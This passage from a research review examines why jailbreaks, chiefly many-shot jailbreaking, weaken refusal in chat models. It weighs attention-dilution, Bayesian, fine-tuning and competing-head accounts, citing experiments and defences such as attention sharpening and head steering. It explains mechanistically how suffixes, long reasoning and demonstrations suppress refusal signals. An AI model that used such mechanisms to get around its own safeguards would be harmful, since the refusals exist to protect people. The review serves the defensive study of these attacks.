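If the average in Chen's formula is replaced with a sum, each demonstration adds its own contribution to the total, much as it adds evidence in Bigelow's belief-dynamics formula. Measuring more points on the curve therefore will not show whether this view or the Bayesian one is correct. The two views differ over which examples should matter. In the Bayesian view, an example counts to the extent that its answer is more probable under unsafe behaviour than under safe behaviour. In the gradient-descent view, its effect depends on how training on it would change the weights, and any answer the model did not expect can change them a good deal.

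The fine-tuning and Bayesian views could be tested with examples that answer harmless questions in a strange style, one that a safe and an unsafe assistant would be equally unlikely to use. These examples are no evidence for unsafe behaviour, so the Bayesian view predicts that putting them in the prompt would not change refusal. If fine-tuning on them nevertheless weakened refusal, the fine-tuning view predicts that putting them in the prompt would weaken it too, and would move the activation at a harmful request in the same direction. A researcher could repeat this with many sets of examples and check whether the shift after real fine-tuning or the strength of the evidence better predicts the effect of the prompt. Neither Chen's team nor Bigelow's ran such a test.

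The placement result is hard to explain under either view. Bigelow's formula counts demonstrations without regard to position, so it too predicts that a refusal has the same effect at the start of a prompt as at the end.

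## The view that context draws attention away from the request

Another account explains jailbreaks by how a model distributes attention over its prompt, which gives position an obvious role. To refuse a harmful request, the model has to carry information from the request to the chat-template tokens and the start of the answer. Only attention can move information between tokens, and each head has a fixed amount of attention to distribute at each position. If the surrounding text receives most of it, less information about the request reaches those later tokens, the refusal signal weakens and the model complies.

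A patching experiment supports the first part of this account. *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* (2026) patched different positions in the prompt to restore refusal in two chat models with about 3 billion parameters. Patches of only one to three tokens worked better just after the harmful words than at the end of the prompt. Refusal therefore seems to start forming in the middle of the request and then has to be carried to the last position.

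### The arithmetic of a fixed budget

Suppose a request has m tokens, and a head gives each of them a score that is s higher than the scores of n other tokens, which all score the same. The softmax then gives the request this share of the head's attention:

share = m × eˢ / (m × eˢ + n)

The table applies the formula to a 20-token request whose tokens each score 3. The numbers are illustrative and do not come from a real model.

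| Other text in the prompt | Request's share of attention |
|---|---|
| 180 tokens scoring 0 | 69% |
| 10,000 tokens scoring 0 | 4% |
| Only a 20-token suffix scoring 5 | 12% |

In the last row, 20 × e⁵ replaces n. A token scoring 5 draws as much attention as 148 tokens scoring 0, so the 20-token suffix has the same effect as about 3,000 ordinary tokens. A short string of high-scoring tokens can therefore draw as much attention away from the request as a long passage.

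To keep its 69 per cent among 10,000 tokens, the request would need a score of about 7 instead of 3. *Let's (not) just put things in Context* (2025) proves more generally that when many other tokens score nearly as high as the relevant one, the relevant token's share shrinks towards zero as the text grows, unless its lead increases with the logarithm of the length. Generating more reasoning doesn't restore that share unless some of the new tokens attend to the relevant one.

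*LaPA²* (2025), a study of controlled text generation, measured a similar decline. As the model wrote more, its attention to a fixed block at the start of the prompt fell roughly in inverse proportion to the length of the text. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) attributes failures to find relevant documents in very large collections to the same spreading of attention, and tries to counter it by multiplying the scores by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the collection's size.

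Real attention heads, however, do not treat all other text alike. According to *FocuSFT* (2026), a study of fine-tuning on long texts, the first few tokens absorb spare attention, and text near the beginning or end of a prompt receives more attention than text in the middle, whether or not it is relevant. The harmful request comes last in a many-shot prompt, so its share of attention may fall less than in the illustration.

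### Attention slipping

Hu, Chen and Ho (2025), in *Attention Slipping*, looked for this loss in successful jailbreaks. They studied four open chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Gemma2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. For each head in each layer, they added up the attention that the last token of the prompt gives to the harmful request. They then compared the total with and without the jailbreaking text:

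attention rate = attention to the request with the added text / attention to the request alone

A rate of 1 means the added text makes no difference, and 0.5 means it halves the attention the request receives. In the illustration, increasing the other tokens from 180 to 10,000 gives a rate of about 0.06.

The team ran a GCG search on 100 harmful requests and calculated the rate in every head at the start and end of the search. The median fell from about 0.8 to about 0.3 in Gemma2-9B and also dropped substantially in the other three models. The suffix stayed the same length throughout, so the fall must come from the tokens the search chose.

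Hu and colleagues started from a finished prompt, because demonstrations do not come from a search that researchers can follow step by step. They replaced a random portion of the text around the request with placeholder tokens, at five levels ranging from all of the text to none. As they restored more of the original text, the attack success rate rose and the attention rate fell. They report this pattern for GCG suffixes, AutoDAN (a method that searches for readable prompts), and many-shot jailbreaking.

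The result for demonstrations suggests that their content matters as well as their length, because the placeholders also take up space in the prompt. But memory limits restricted the team to 8 demonstrations per prompt, compared with up to 256 in the study by Anil and colleagues. We can't tell from 8 whether the rate keeps falling with hundreds of demonstrations, or whether its fall follows the power law.

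The success rate changed along with these measured attention rates, but the loss of attention could be a side effect. Restoring the demonstrations also restores any evidence they give about how to behave, and the same curves would appear if that evidence caused the jailbreak. The median over all heads is also weak evidence about the few heads that may matter for refusal, which could keep attending to the request while most heads attend to it less.

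### Sharpening attention

Hu and colleagues then built attention sharpening, a defence that changes attention directly by dividing the scores by a temperature T below 1 before the softmax. Setting T to 0.5 doubles the differences between scores, so the head concentrates on fewer tokens. The method redistributes attention within the prompt without changing the prompt's total share.

The researchers tested the defence on prompts that had already succeeded, so the attack success rate without it was 100 per cent by design. They also had GPT-4 compare each model's answers to 805 ordinary instructions with those of an older OpenAI model. The win rate is the percentage of comparisons that the tested model won.

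| Model | Attack success with sharpening (%) | Win rate without sharpening (%) | Win rate with sharpening (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 75 | 79.5 | 78.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53 | 79.1 | 76.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47 | 86.8 | 84.4 |
| Gemma2-9B | 28 | 87.1 | 84.4 |

On average, about half of the attacks still succeeded. The results combine four types of jailbreak, so they do not show how well sharpening works against demonstrations in particular.

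The team also searched for new suffixes against models that already had the defence. Averaged over the four models, the attack success rate was 42 per cent without sharpening, 34 per cent at a temperature of 0.4 and 23 per cent at 0.2. The rate fell most for Qwen2.5-7B, from 63 to 11 per cent at the lowest temperature. Llama-3.1-8B was already hard to attack with GCG, and its rate fell only from 11 to 9 per cent. Lower temperatures also made ordinary answers worse.

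It is less clear that sharpening works by returning attention to the request, because it strengthens attention to whatever text the head already favours. In the illustration, a temperature of 0.5 raises the request's share of attention among 10,000 tokens from 4 to 45 per cent. When the request competes with the high-scoring suffix, however, the same temperature lowers its share from 12 to 2 per cent, because sharpening doubles the suffix's lead in score.

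Hu and colleagues recognise this and offer two explanations for their results. Sharpening may concentrate attention on the harmful request and trigger a refusal. It may also concentrate attention on the jailbreaking text, so that the model loses track of the request and fails to give a harmful answer on the subject. The classifier they used would count the attack as a failure in either case, so a lower success rate is weak evidence that the model has started attending to the request again.

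### The refusal signal during long reasoning

In *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking*, Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2025) measured the refusal signal itself as the context grew. The context was the model's own reasoning about an unrelated puzzle. They worked mainly with Qwen3-14B, an open reasoning model with 40 layers.

They first computed a refusal direction and checked that it affected behaviour. Removing it raised the model's answer rate on harmful requests from 11 to 91 per cent, and adding it cut the rate on harmless requests from 94 to 1 per cent. They then measured the strength of this direction (x · r) at the last input token, which they call the refusal component.

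The team had the model write about 47,000 tokens of puzzle reasoning, then removed tokens from the middle to make versions of about 1,000, 3,000, 11,000, 21,000 and 31,000 tokens. All the versions started and ended with the same reasoning. They compared harmful requests, the same requests inside a simple role-play template, and harmless requests, with the same puzzle in each prompt.

The refusal component was near zero in the early layers and became pronounced after about layer 15. For both kinds of harmful request, it fell consistently as the reasoning grew longer, most of all in the late layers. It barely changed for harmless requests, so longer reasoning does not push every prompt away from refusal. GPT-OSS-20B showed a similar but weaker pattern between 1,000 and 8,000 tokens. Zhao and colleagues call this refusal dilution.

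The researchers measured the refusal signal at a token at the end of the puzzle reasoning and left out the model's later reasoning about the request. The signal might be weak at that point partly because the model was still working on the puzzle. The experiment does not show how much of the signal would have returned when the model turned to the request.

To test whether attention explained the fall, Zhao and colleagues divided each head's attention to the harmful request by its attention to the puzzle in the prompt. The average ratio fell from 0.190 with 1,000 tokens of reasoning to 0.158 with 4,000, most clearly in layers 15 to 35. They did not measure the ratio at 47,000 tokens, where the refusal component was lowest.

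Softmax arithmetic alone would not produce this decline. Adding text to a prompt increases the denominator equally for the request and the puzzle, so if their scores stayed the same, the ratio of their attention weights would not change. Long reasoning must also have changed the heads' queries so that the request scored lower relative to the puzzle. This is still a loss of attention to the request, but after thousands of tokens of reasoning about a puzzle, a model may attend to it more for reasons unrelated to length.

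As a causal test, the researchers switched off the heads in layers 15 to 35 whose attention to the request fell most consistently with length. This weakened the refusal component more than switching off the same number of random heads, and heads in layers 15 to 23 had a larger effect than later ones. The paper gives the number of heads as 60 in the text and 6 in the figures. The test shows that the selected heads support refusal, but not that their loss of attention caused the fall in the refusal component. Showing that would require restoring the attention in a long prompt and checking whether the refusal component recovered.

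Other work on reasoning models suggests that length alone has little effect. *Does Deeper Reasoning Compromise Alignment?* (Wu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) identifies attention dilution as the root cause of weaker safety under long reasoning. In its tests, however, three reasoning models allowed up to 4,096 reasoning tokens still refused at least 99.6 per cent of plainly worded harmful requests. Refusals fell substantially only when the researchers also disguised the request. With one such method, Qwen3-8B refused 92 per cent of requests without reasoning and 57 per cent with it. If dilution contributed, it apparently did so only when the disguise had already weakened the signal that the request was harmful.

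In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained a simple classifier to estimate from a model's internal state whether it would refuse, and applied it at each token of the reasoning. In poorly aligned models, the refusal score rose, levelled off and then dropped abruptly at the last few tokens, the fixed markers that close the reasoning. Under gradual dilution, the score would decline steadily. The team traced much of the drop to a small number of attention heads that suppress refusal. Switching off about 3 per cent of heads brought the attack success rate below 10 per cent.

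The two findings may be compatible, because Yin's models reasoned about the harmful request and Zhao's model reasoned about something else. Reasoning length also had some effect in Yin's study, where cutting the reasoning short reduced the drop in the refusal signal and increased refusals. But a model can evidently keep that signal through a long chain of thought and lose it only at the end, and this late loss needs a separate explanation.

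### Attention weight and influence

Most of the evidence for this view consists of attention weights, which can fall without changing what a head contributes. *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (2023) explains that a head can learn to make the value vectors of irrelevant tokens close to zero. If the request's share of attention then falls from 69 to 4 per cent, the head's output shrinks but keeps its direction, and the model's normalisation step can restore its size. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) warns that high weights can mislead too, since attention maps often make the first token of a text look important when it only collects spare attention.

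The dominance score avoids this problem by measuring what heads write, but Ben-Tov's team applied it to suffixes and other short strings placed after the request. Some jailbreaks also do not fit the simple version of the account. Eddoubi's team found that strings placed before the request could succeed even though most layers gave more weight to the request than to the strings.

*The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) points out that a role or scenario placed before a request, unlike a suffix, can also change the model's states at the request tokens. A model could therefore attend strongly to the request and still comply because those states have changed, and its attention weights would not show the change.

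### Heads that keep finding the harmful text

The arithmetic also assumes that a head's preference for the request stays fixed as the prompt grows. Some heads are selective enough to limit the loss of attention. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) studied this in guardrails, which are models trained to label text as safe or unsafe. They placed harmful samples in harmless Wikipedia text and increased the total length 128-fold, from 256 to 32,768 words. In the six guardrails they examined internally, average attention to the harmful sample fell only by a factor of 3 to 5.

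The 5 per cent of attention heads that attended most to the harmful sample accounted for 28 to 52 per cent of all the attention it received, depending on the model. Many of these heads also ranked highly in the general-purpose models that developers had fine-tuned into guardrails. Fine-tuning had mostly strengthened existing heads, so ordinary chat models probably have similar ones.

Even with these heads, the share of harmful samples that guardrails detected dropped by about 50 percentage points over the range, across 15 configurations. Moderate dilution can therefore accompany a serious loss of detection. This supports the attention view, at least for classifiers reading harmless filler.

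Chen, Wu and Hu also tested interventions on the six guardrails, which detected 47.8 per cent of harmful samples in texts of 8,000 to 32,000 words. When they hid everything except the sample and the template tokens, detection rose to 70.2 per cent. When they kept the same amount of random filler instead of the sample, detection fell to 24.0 per cent, so shortening the input did not help by itself. Multiplying the selective heads' attention to the harmful sample by eight raised detection by 6.4 percentage points, while the same change in randomly chosen heads had almost no effect.

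This is the most direct causal evidence that attention to harmful text matters in long inputs, although the gain from the selective heads was small compared with what the guardrails had lost. Sharpening those heads, which does not require knowing where the harmful text is, raised detection scores by 12.6 points on average across five test sets. The researchers say the correlations they found among attention, internal scores and decisions are consistent with a causal chain but do not prove one. In addition, a guardrail only has to label a text, whereas a chat model has to decide what to write next.

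Interventions on models during generation have given this view mixed support. In a prefilling test, *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) cut some of the answer's attention to the supplied opening, and refusals rose from 3 to 24 per cent, compared with 1 per cent after an equal cut elsewhere. The supplied words evidently act partly through attention, but most answers still complied. *When Thinking Backfires* (2025) found that some attention heads that support refusal in reasoning models focus on an empty reasoning section rather than the request, and that removing them reduced refusals. Refusal can therefore also depend on attention to parts of the prompt other than the request.

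### Cases where the request is not the problem

Dilution explains many-shot jailbreaking less well than it does attacks that use a long unrelated passage, because the demonstrations are themselves harmful. An attention head that responds to harmful content would respond to it throughout the prompt. When Chen, Wu and Hu filled the context with copies of the harmful sample, attention to harmful text did not fall, and detection dropped by 18 percentage points instead of 51. Defenders of the attention view would have to explain why a chat model needs to attend to the last harmful question in particular, when the earlier ones are just as visible.

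The insult task in Anil and colleagues' study is a clearer exception, because its final question contained nothing to refuse, yet the negative log-likelihood of the insults followed the same kind of power law as that of harmful answers.

The refusal example that almost stopped many-shot jailbreaking is also hard to explain by attention alone. It came after the user's request, so it added text that competed with the request for attention, and its recent position probably helped it compete. If only the amount of attention on the request mattered, the attack should have become slightly easier. Because the attack nearly always failed, the content of the competing text can matter more than how much attention the request has left.

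## The view that pattern-continuing heads outcompete refusal heads

Some heads copy patterns from earlier text and make the model continue them, while others carry signs of harm forward and make the model refuse. On this view, the two groups compete, and the context determines which has the larger effect. A prompt full of compliant answers gives the pattern-continuing heads more to copy, so they can outweigh the refusal heads even if those heads still attend to the request. Measuring how much attention the request receives does not show what the heads write when they attend to other text.

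### How an induction head continues a sequence

The best understood pattern-continuing component is the induction head. Given the sequence "maple oak birch maple oak", and assuming each word is one token, most language models will continue with "birch". In the simplest case, two heads in different layers produce that answer.

In a prompt that contains "oak birch" and later ends with "oak", a previous-token head in an early layer attends from each position to the token just before it and copies that token's identity into the residual stream. The vector at "birch" then encodes both "birch" and the fact that "oak" came before it. At the final "oak", the query of an induction head in a later layer matches positions that follow an earlier "oak". Only "birch" has a matching key, so it gets most of the attention weight. The induction head copies the identity of "birch" to the final position, which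 raises the score of "birch" as the next token. Barez and colleagues point out that the induction head cannot do this alone, because it needs the earlier head to mark the right position.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) defines induction heads by this narrow copying behaviour and then argues that they do much more. The early evidence came from attention-only models with one to three layers. Induction heads appeared abruptly during training, just as the models became better at using their context, and removing the heads made the models worse at using it. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) compares induction heads with a rival explanation for in-context learning, function-vector heads, which write a compact representation of the task that the examples share. Barez and colleagues note that the mechanism is more complex in larger models.

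Token copying alone can't explain many-shot jailbreaking, because the harmful answer to the final question usually appears nowhere in the prompt. A head would have to copy something more general, such as the pattern of answering harmful questions.

### Heads that copy wrong answers

Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, found heads that copy from demonstrations even when this makes the model's answers worse. They gave 11 models up to 40 labelled examples from text-classification datasets. Some prompts had correct labels, while others had consistently swapped labels, so that every positive film review might be labelled "negative".

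In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, accuracy after 40 examples was 28 percentage points lower with swapped labels than with correct ones. On tasks with more than two labels, the model increasingly chose the wrong label that the examples implied.

To see where this happened, the team converted the residual stream after each layer into a prediction, as if the model ended there. Accuracy with correct and swapped labels was similar in the early layers and then diverged sharply. In GPT-J, this happened between layers 13 and 14 for almost every dataset. Switching off all the attention heads after layer 16 raised GPT-J's accuracy with swapped labels from 37 to 48 per cent, while switching off the MLPs in those layers had almost no effect. The result was weaker in other models, and in GPT-NeoX, which has 20 billion parameters, switching off the late heads did not help.

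The researchers then looked for late heads that attend to the labels of earlier examples in the same class as the current input and make the model more likely to repeat those labels. Removing five such heads, about 1 per cent of the total, closed an average of 38.9 per cent of the accuracy gap between correct and swapped labels over 14 datasets, with a negligible effect on accuracy when the labels were correct.

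This is the closest direct test of whether demonstrations work through copying heads, but it leaves more than half of the gap unexplained. The heads only had to copy a wrong label, which is a single word already in the prompt. The tasks also included nothing the model would refuse, so the heads did not have to overcome safety training.

### Two simple routes to a power law

Anil and colleagues used a simplified model based on induction heads to show why many-shot jailbreaking might follow a power law. In the early layers, the last token of each demonstration collects its information. A single head in a middle layer attends equally to these last tokens and copies their average to the final question. The remaining layers answer the question using that average and nothing else from the prompt. With the demonstrations "banana yellow, grass green, blood red" and the final word "sky", the head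 would pass on something like the instruction to name a colour.

Let vᵢ be what the head would write if it attended only to demonstration i. After n demonstrations it writes

hₙ = (v₁ + … + vₙ) / n

Because the demonstrations are a random sample, hₙ varies around the average for all possible demonstrations, and its variance shrinks in proportion to 1/n. If the probability of a harmful answer depends smoothly on hₙ, deviations in opposite directions cancel out to a first approximation. What remains depends on the variance and on how sharply the probability curves:

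average success ≈ limit + c / n

For example, suppose each demonstration writes either 0 or 2 with equal probability, and the probability of success is 0.9 − 0.2 × (hₙ − 1)². Average success is 0.7 with one demonstration, 0.88 with 10 and 0.898 with 100. The gap between average success and 0.9 shrinks tenfold each time the number of demonstrations grows tenfold, which is a power law with exponent 1.

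The other route depends on the special token at the start of the text, which always receives some attention. If its score is lower than that of each demonstration by δ, its share of the head's attention is

share = e^(−δ) / (n + e^(−δ))

With equal scores (δ = 0), the share falls from 50 per cent with one demonstration to 9 per cent with 10 and 1 per cent with 100. As the share shrinks, the head's output approaches what the demonstrations alone would produce, and the difference is again roughly proportional to 1/n.

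Anil and colleagues left it to later work to test whether either mechanism operates in a real model. Both mechanisms give an exponent of 1 for the negative log-likelihood at every model size, but the slope measured on the insult task was steeper in larger versions of Claude 2.0. In the averaging mechanism, extra demonstrations only reduce noise, so one demonstration moves the head's output as far, on average, as 256 do. This fits badly with a success rate that starts near zero.

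The start-token mechanism fits that slow start better if the start token scores higher than the demonstrations. If it receives as much attention as 100 demonstrations would, the start token's share of attention is 95 per cent with 5 demonstrations and 28 per cent with 256. That share has the same form as the bounded power law, with n₀ at 100 and an exponent of 1. Neither mechanism includes any refusal heads, so they describe only how the demonstrations' influence might grow, not what it has to overcome.

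### Continuation heads and safety heads

Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*, looked for pattern-continuing heads and refusal heads in two 7-billion-parameter chat models, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They used pairs of prompts with the same harmful request and the same agreeing phrase. In the clean prompt, the phrase was part of the user's message, and the models usually refused. In the jailbreak prompt, the phrase came after the user's message, where the model's answer begins, and the models complied much more often. This setup resembles the prefilling tests described earlier.

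The team used path patching to find the heads responsible for the difference. This is patching applied to one head at a time and scored by how the probabilities for the next token change:

effect = KL(clean ‖ jailbreak) − KL(clean ‖ patched)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the clean run. If the jailbreak run has a divergence of 5, and copying one head's output from the clean run lowers it to 3, that head has an effect of 2. A head that plays no part leaves the divergence at 5 and has an effect of 0.

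The paper describes copying in the opposite direction, from the jailbreak run into the clean run. In that direction, the formula would give an irrelevant head the highest score, because patching it would barely change the clean run. The team reports that most heads had only minor effects, so the mistake is probably in the description, not the experiment.

In Llama-2, the heads with pronounced effects were mostly in layers 15 to 17 and 25 to 27. The team switched off the ten highest-scoring heads one at a time, and called a head a safety head if this raised the attack success rate and a continuation head if it lowered the rate. They then changed three heads of each kind together. The table gives the percentage of jailbreak prompts that succeeded in Llama-2 on three sets of harmful requests.

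| Change | AdvBench | JailbreakBench | MaliciousInstruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.0 | 26.0 | 58.0 |
| Safety heads off | 34.0 | 38.0 | 75.0 |
| Safety heads × 5 | 4.4 | 16.0 | 16.0 |
| Continuation heads off | 11.2 | 20.0 | 44.0 |
| Continuation heads × 5 | 64.2 | 63.0 | 92.0 |
| Random heads off | 15.6 | 25.0 | 58.0 |

The two groups of heads clearly have opposite effects, and random heads have almost none. But the three continuation heads account for only part of the jailbreak, since most of the successful attacks still worked without them. The large increases in the success rate came from multiplying these heads' output by five, which probably puts the model in states that no ordinary prompt would produce. The label "continuation head" also describes only an effect on the success rate, and Deng's team reports no test of whether these heads copy repeated patterns as induction heads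 do.

The safety heads seem to do different jobs in the two models. When asked only whether a request was harmful, Llama-2 recognised 89.0 per cent of harmful requests with its safety heads on and 51.5 per cent with them switched off. Qwen recognised 97.1 per cent either way, so its safety heads probably help turn recognition into refusal.

Deng's team built a defence on the competition, called Head Competition Steering. For each new token, the model runs three times: once normally, once with the safety heads amplified and once with the continuation heads amplified. The defence combines the resulting token scores:

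scores = normal + α × (safety − continuation)

α sets the strength of the steering. Because three runs per token take a lot of compute, the team also trained a copy of each model to imitate the steered answers in a single run. The first two columns of numbers below are attack success rates, and the last two are scores on tests of general knowledge and instruction following.

| Model | JailbreakBench | MaliciousInstruct | Knowledge | Instructions |
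|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, no defence | 26 | 58 | 47.1 | 31.6 |
| Llama-2, steered | 11 | 10 | 48.1 | 29.8 |
| Llama-2, trained copy | 9 | 12 | 47.7 | 31.4 |
| Qwen2.5, no defence | 36 | 68 | 74.1 | 72.5 |
| Qwen2.5, steered | 9 | 7 | 71.8 | 61.6 |
| Qwen2.5, trained copy | 8 | 5 | 74.1 | 71.9 |

Steering with random heads barely lowered the success rates, so the choice of heads matters. Steering made Qwen noticeably worse at following instructions, but the trained copy recovered almost all of the loss. The team chose α using the same two sets of requests that appear in the table, so the success rates may be somewhat optimistic. They tested only one kind of jailbreak and left suffixes, role-play and gradual conversations for later work.

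*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* supports the idea that the tendency to continue a supplied opening comes from pre-training. In a base model, blocking attention from the early part of the answer to the opening reduced harmful content from 64 to 25 per cent, while blocking an equal amount of attention elsewhere left it at 64 per cent. A base model has no refusal training to overcome, so the study concludes that the opening works mostly through ordinary continuation.

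The same study has some evidence of competition. With a weakened opening, one model refused 41 of 70 harmful requests and complied with 29. The stronger the harm signal in its internal state, the more likely it was to refuse, although the relationship was only moderate. We would expect this pattern if the opening and the harm signal have effects of similar size. With the full opening, nearly every request succeeded.

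### Detecting a request and routing it to refusal

Qwen's safety heads suggest that a model can recognise a request as harmful without refusing it. Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, studied the gap between recognition and refusal in nine open models from five developers. He used political censorship as the test case because models give very different answers to the same sensitive question.

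Simple classifiers separated politically sensitive questions from ordinary ones perfectly at every layer tested. But they did equally well at separating food from technology and at learning randomly shuffled labels, so their perfect scores were not evidence that the models represent political sensitivity. In a better test, Frank trained the classifier on five sensitive topics and tested it on a sixth. It scored between 94 and 100 per cent at the best layer of each of the eight models reported, which indicates that they represent political sensitivity in general.

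Frank then removed the political-sensitivity direction from four models. Three of them stopped censoring and mostly gave accurate answers. The fourth, Qwen3-8B, often gave facts about the wrong event, apparently because it stores knowledge of the topic along the same direction. Another model, Yi-1.5-9B, detected sensitive topics but never refused them in English. However, Frank excluded it from the main results because of data quality problems.

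On this evidence, developers' training leaves the detection in place and changes what the model does next. Frank calls this second step routing, and refusal is one of its possible outcomes. Between Qwen3-8B and the newer Qwen3.5 models, refusals of Chinese-language political questions fell from 25 per cent to zero while the answers became more slanted. Frank inferred routing from the effects of interventions and did not locate it in particular components.

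### Gate heads and amplifier heads

*How Alignment Routes* (Frank, 2026) examines the components that produce refusal. In Qwen3-8B, a signal that a question is politically sensitive forms in layers 15 and 16. A gate head in layer 17 attends to the sensitive word, but in a matched harmless question it attends to punctuation. The gate head writes a routing vector into the residual stream. Amplifier heads in later layers, which attend mostly to formatting and position tokens, then strengthen the signal towards refusal.

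Frank ran the full set of four tests on Qwen3-8B, Phi-4-mini and Gemma-2-2B, using political censorship and refusals of harmful requests as the two cases. The tests answer different questions:

- Direct attribution measures how far each head's output favours refusal words over an ordinary answer. In Qwen, the gate ranked only 292nd of 1,152 heads, so this test alone would have missed it.
- Directional intervention weakens the detection signal inside one head and measures how much more likely a normal answer becomes. An amplifier in layer 22 had the largest effect in Qwen.
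- Interchange swaps one head's output between a sensitive question and a matched harmless one. The gate had the strongest combined effect of the ten Qwen heads tested, but putting its harmless output into the sensitive question closed only 1.1 per cent of the gap in negative log-likelihood. The corresponding figures were 3.4 per cent in Phi and 8.5 per cent in Gemma.
- Knockout removes the gate and measures the later heads. The contributions of five of six later heads fell in Qwen, three of five in Phi and two of three in Gemma.

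These effects were small but larger than those expected by chance or produced by comparison heads. On 20 pairs of questions in Qwen, removing the gate reduced the later heads' contributions by 10.5 per cent on average, compared with 3.9 per cent when random heads at similar depths were removed. The gate therefore seems to help start the process but not determine the result. MLPs also produced a substantial share of the refusal signal, from about 23 per cent on varied questions to 61 per cent on single-topic questions. Frank did not break that share down into features.

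Frank screened candidate heads in nine other models, with between 2 and 72 billion parameters, but did not run the knockout test on them. The screens show where a gate might be but do not establish that the same circuit exists in those models. In each of four pairs of models from the same generation, the largest effect of a single head was smaller in the bigger model.

Frank also wrote requests in a simple letter-substitution cipher to test the gate on text that is harder for it to recognise. The models mostly treated the text as a puzzle to decode and did not refuse. The detection signal fell by 66 per cent in Qwen at its strongest layer, 88 per cent in Phi and 70 per cent in Gemma. Swapping the gate's output had about 99 per cent less effect in Phi and Gemma, and 70 per cent less in Qwen.

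In Phi, the detection signal rose again in layers 24 to 29, too late for a gate in layer 13 to use it. When Frank copied the gate's output from the plain-text request into the encoded run, an automated check counted 58 refusals in 120 answers, up from none. The same experiment produced no refusals in Qwen, but Qwen had refused only 9 of the 120 requests in plain text, so there was little to restore.

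The cipher experiment shows how refusal can fail when a signal reaches the gate too late or too weakly. Many-shot jailbreaking doesn't hide the request, so the gate should be able to detect it. If routing fails there too, the cause is probably in the gate or the layers after it.

### Why removing one head often changes little

Even if refusal depends on a circuit, removing one head may not break it, because models often compensate for the loss. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers disabled one attention layer, another layer partly compensated. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found the same for many individual heads in later layers, although removing a head still had a small effect. Induction heads are redundant too. According to *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), their contributions add up, and the heads that form later in training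 focus on the labels that earlier ones copy badly.

Frank's test on Phi shows how much this can matter. Human raters judged 33 answers to harmful requests in each condition.

| Heads removed from Phi-4-mini | Refusals out of 33 |
|---|---|
| None | 33 |
| The gate | 32 |
| Five heads in the gate's layer | 30 |
| Ten heads across several layers | 8 |
| 26 heads from an earlier selection | 14 |

Removing the gate alone had no clear effect on the answers, even though the internal tests had identified it as the trigger. Frank's experiment did not include removing ten random heads as a control, so general damage to the model could explain part of the fall to 8. But removing 26 heads had less effect than removing the ten, which suggests that the choice of heads mattered more than their number. In Gemma, removing a group of heads reduced refusals only from 30 to 29 out of 30, so the circuit found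 there has little demonstrated influence on the model's answers.

Redundancy also affects how we read Deng's classification, which began by switching off heads one at a time. A head would look neutral in that test if other heads could do its work, so the true groups may be larger than three or four heads. Finding no effect from switching off a single head is therefore weak evidence against the competition view. But redundancy can't explain every negative result, because removing a larger group should eventually have an effect if the view is right.

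Some models seem to concentrate refusal in fewer heads than others. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (2025) ranked Llama-2's heads by their influence on safety and found that jailbreak prompts consistently lowered the combined influence of the top eight. Yin and colleagues add that attacks suppress some safety-related heads while others stay active. In the earlier experiment on reasoning models by a different team, Yin and colleagues, switching off refusal-suppressing heads made harmful answers rare. This supports the idea of opposing groups and shows that intervening on groups of heads can work where intervening on single heads fails.

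### From these circuits to many demonstrations

None of these experiments tracked the heads while adding demonstrations of compliance to a prompt. Researchers have tested copying on repeated sequences and wrong labels, opposing heads on answers that begin with agreement, and the gate on single questions. Applying the account to many-shot jailbreaking means inferring that pattern-continuing heads keep growing stronger as demonstrations are added, and that these heads are the ones that outweigh refusal.

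The scaling law somewhat supports the inference. Pre-training gives a model its pattern-continuing heads, and their effect could grow with each demonstration, which would determine the slope. Safety training would add a refusal signal that does not depend on the number of demonstrations, so it would mainly change the intercept, as Anil and colleagues found. The view is also consistent with the insult task, where there is nothing to refuse, so little would counteract the pattern-continuing heads.

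Halawi's copying heads suggest why one added refusal does not make a model refuse everything. Those heads attend to the labels of earlier inputs that resemble the current one, so a similar head could copy a refusal when the new request is also harmful and ignore it when the request is harmless. But dozens of earlier harmful questions with compliant answers would match a harmful request just as well, and the view does not explain why a refusal at the end of the prompt would outweigh them. A preference for recent examples would explain this, though none of the studies measured it in these heads.

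The competition view also suggests a testable difference between suffixes and demonstrations. A suffix draws attention away from the request in the heads that Arditi and colleagues found to write the refusal direction, so it seems to work mainly by weakening refusal. If demonstrations work mainly by strengthening pattern continuation, switching off a group of pattern-continuing heads should make many-shot jailbreaking fail more often while leaving suffix attacks largely unaffected. It should also flatten the slope of the power law, while amplifying the safety heads should only raise the intercept. If switching off the pattern-continuing heads reduced both attacks equally, those heads would be part of how the model complies with any request, and their role in Deng's experiments would be weak evidence about how demonstrations work.

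## Does the length of the context matter, or its content?

Besides switching off heads, researchers can separate the accounts by changing the context's content while keeping its length the same, because the accounts differ on which kinds of text should weaken refusal. If a loss of attention to the request is enough, any long text should work, even nonsense. In the Bayesian and fine-tuning views, the effect depends on what the examples show. If pattern-continuing heads are responsible, the text has to contain a pattern to continue, so the question-and-answer layout and the apparent speaker should matter.

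The table shows how each account predicts compliance with a harmful request will change when a long text of each kind comes before the request. These predictions are inferences from the accounts, whose supporters might dispute some of them.

| Text before the request | Lost attention | Evidence | Fine-tuning | Pattern-continuing heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful questions with compliant answers | Rises | Rises | Rises | Rises |
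| Harmless questions with helpful answers | Rises | Little change, or falls | Depends on what such training does to refusal | Rises if the heads copy the habit of answering |
| Unrelated prose | Rises | Little change | Little change | Little change |
| Harmful advice presented as documents | Rises | Little change | Unclear | Little change |

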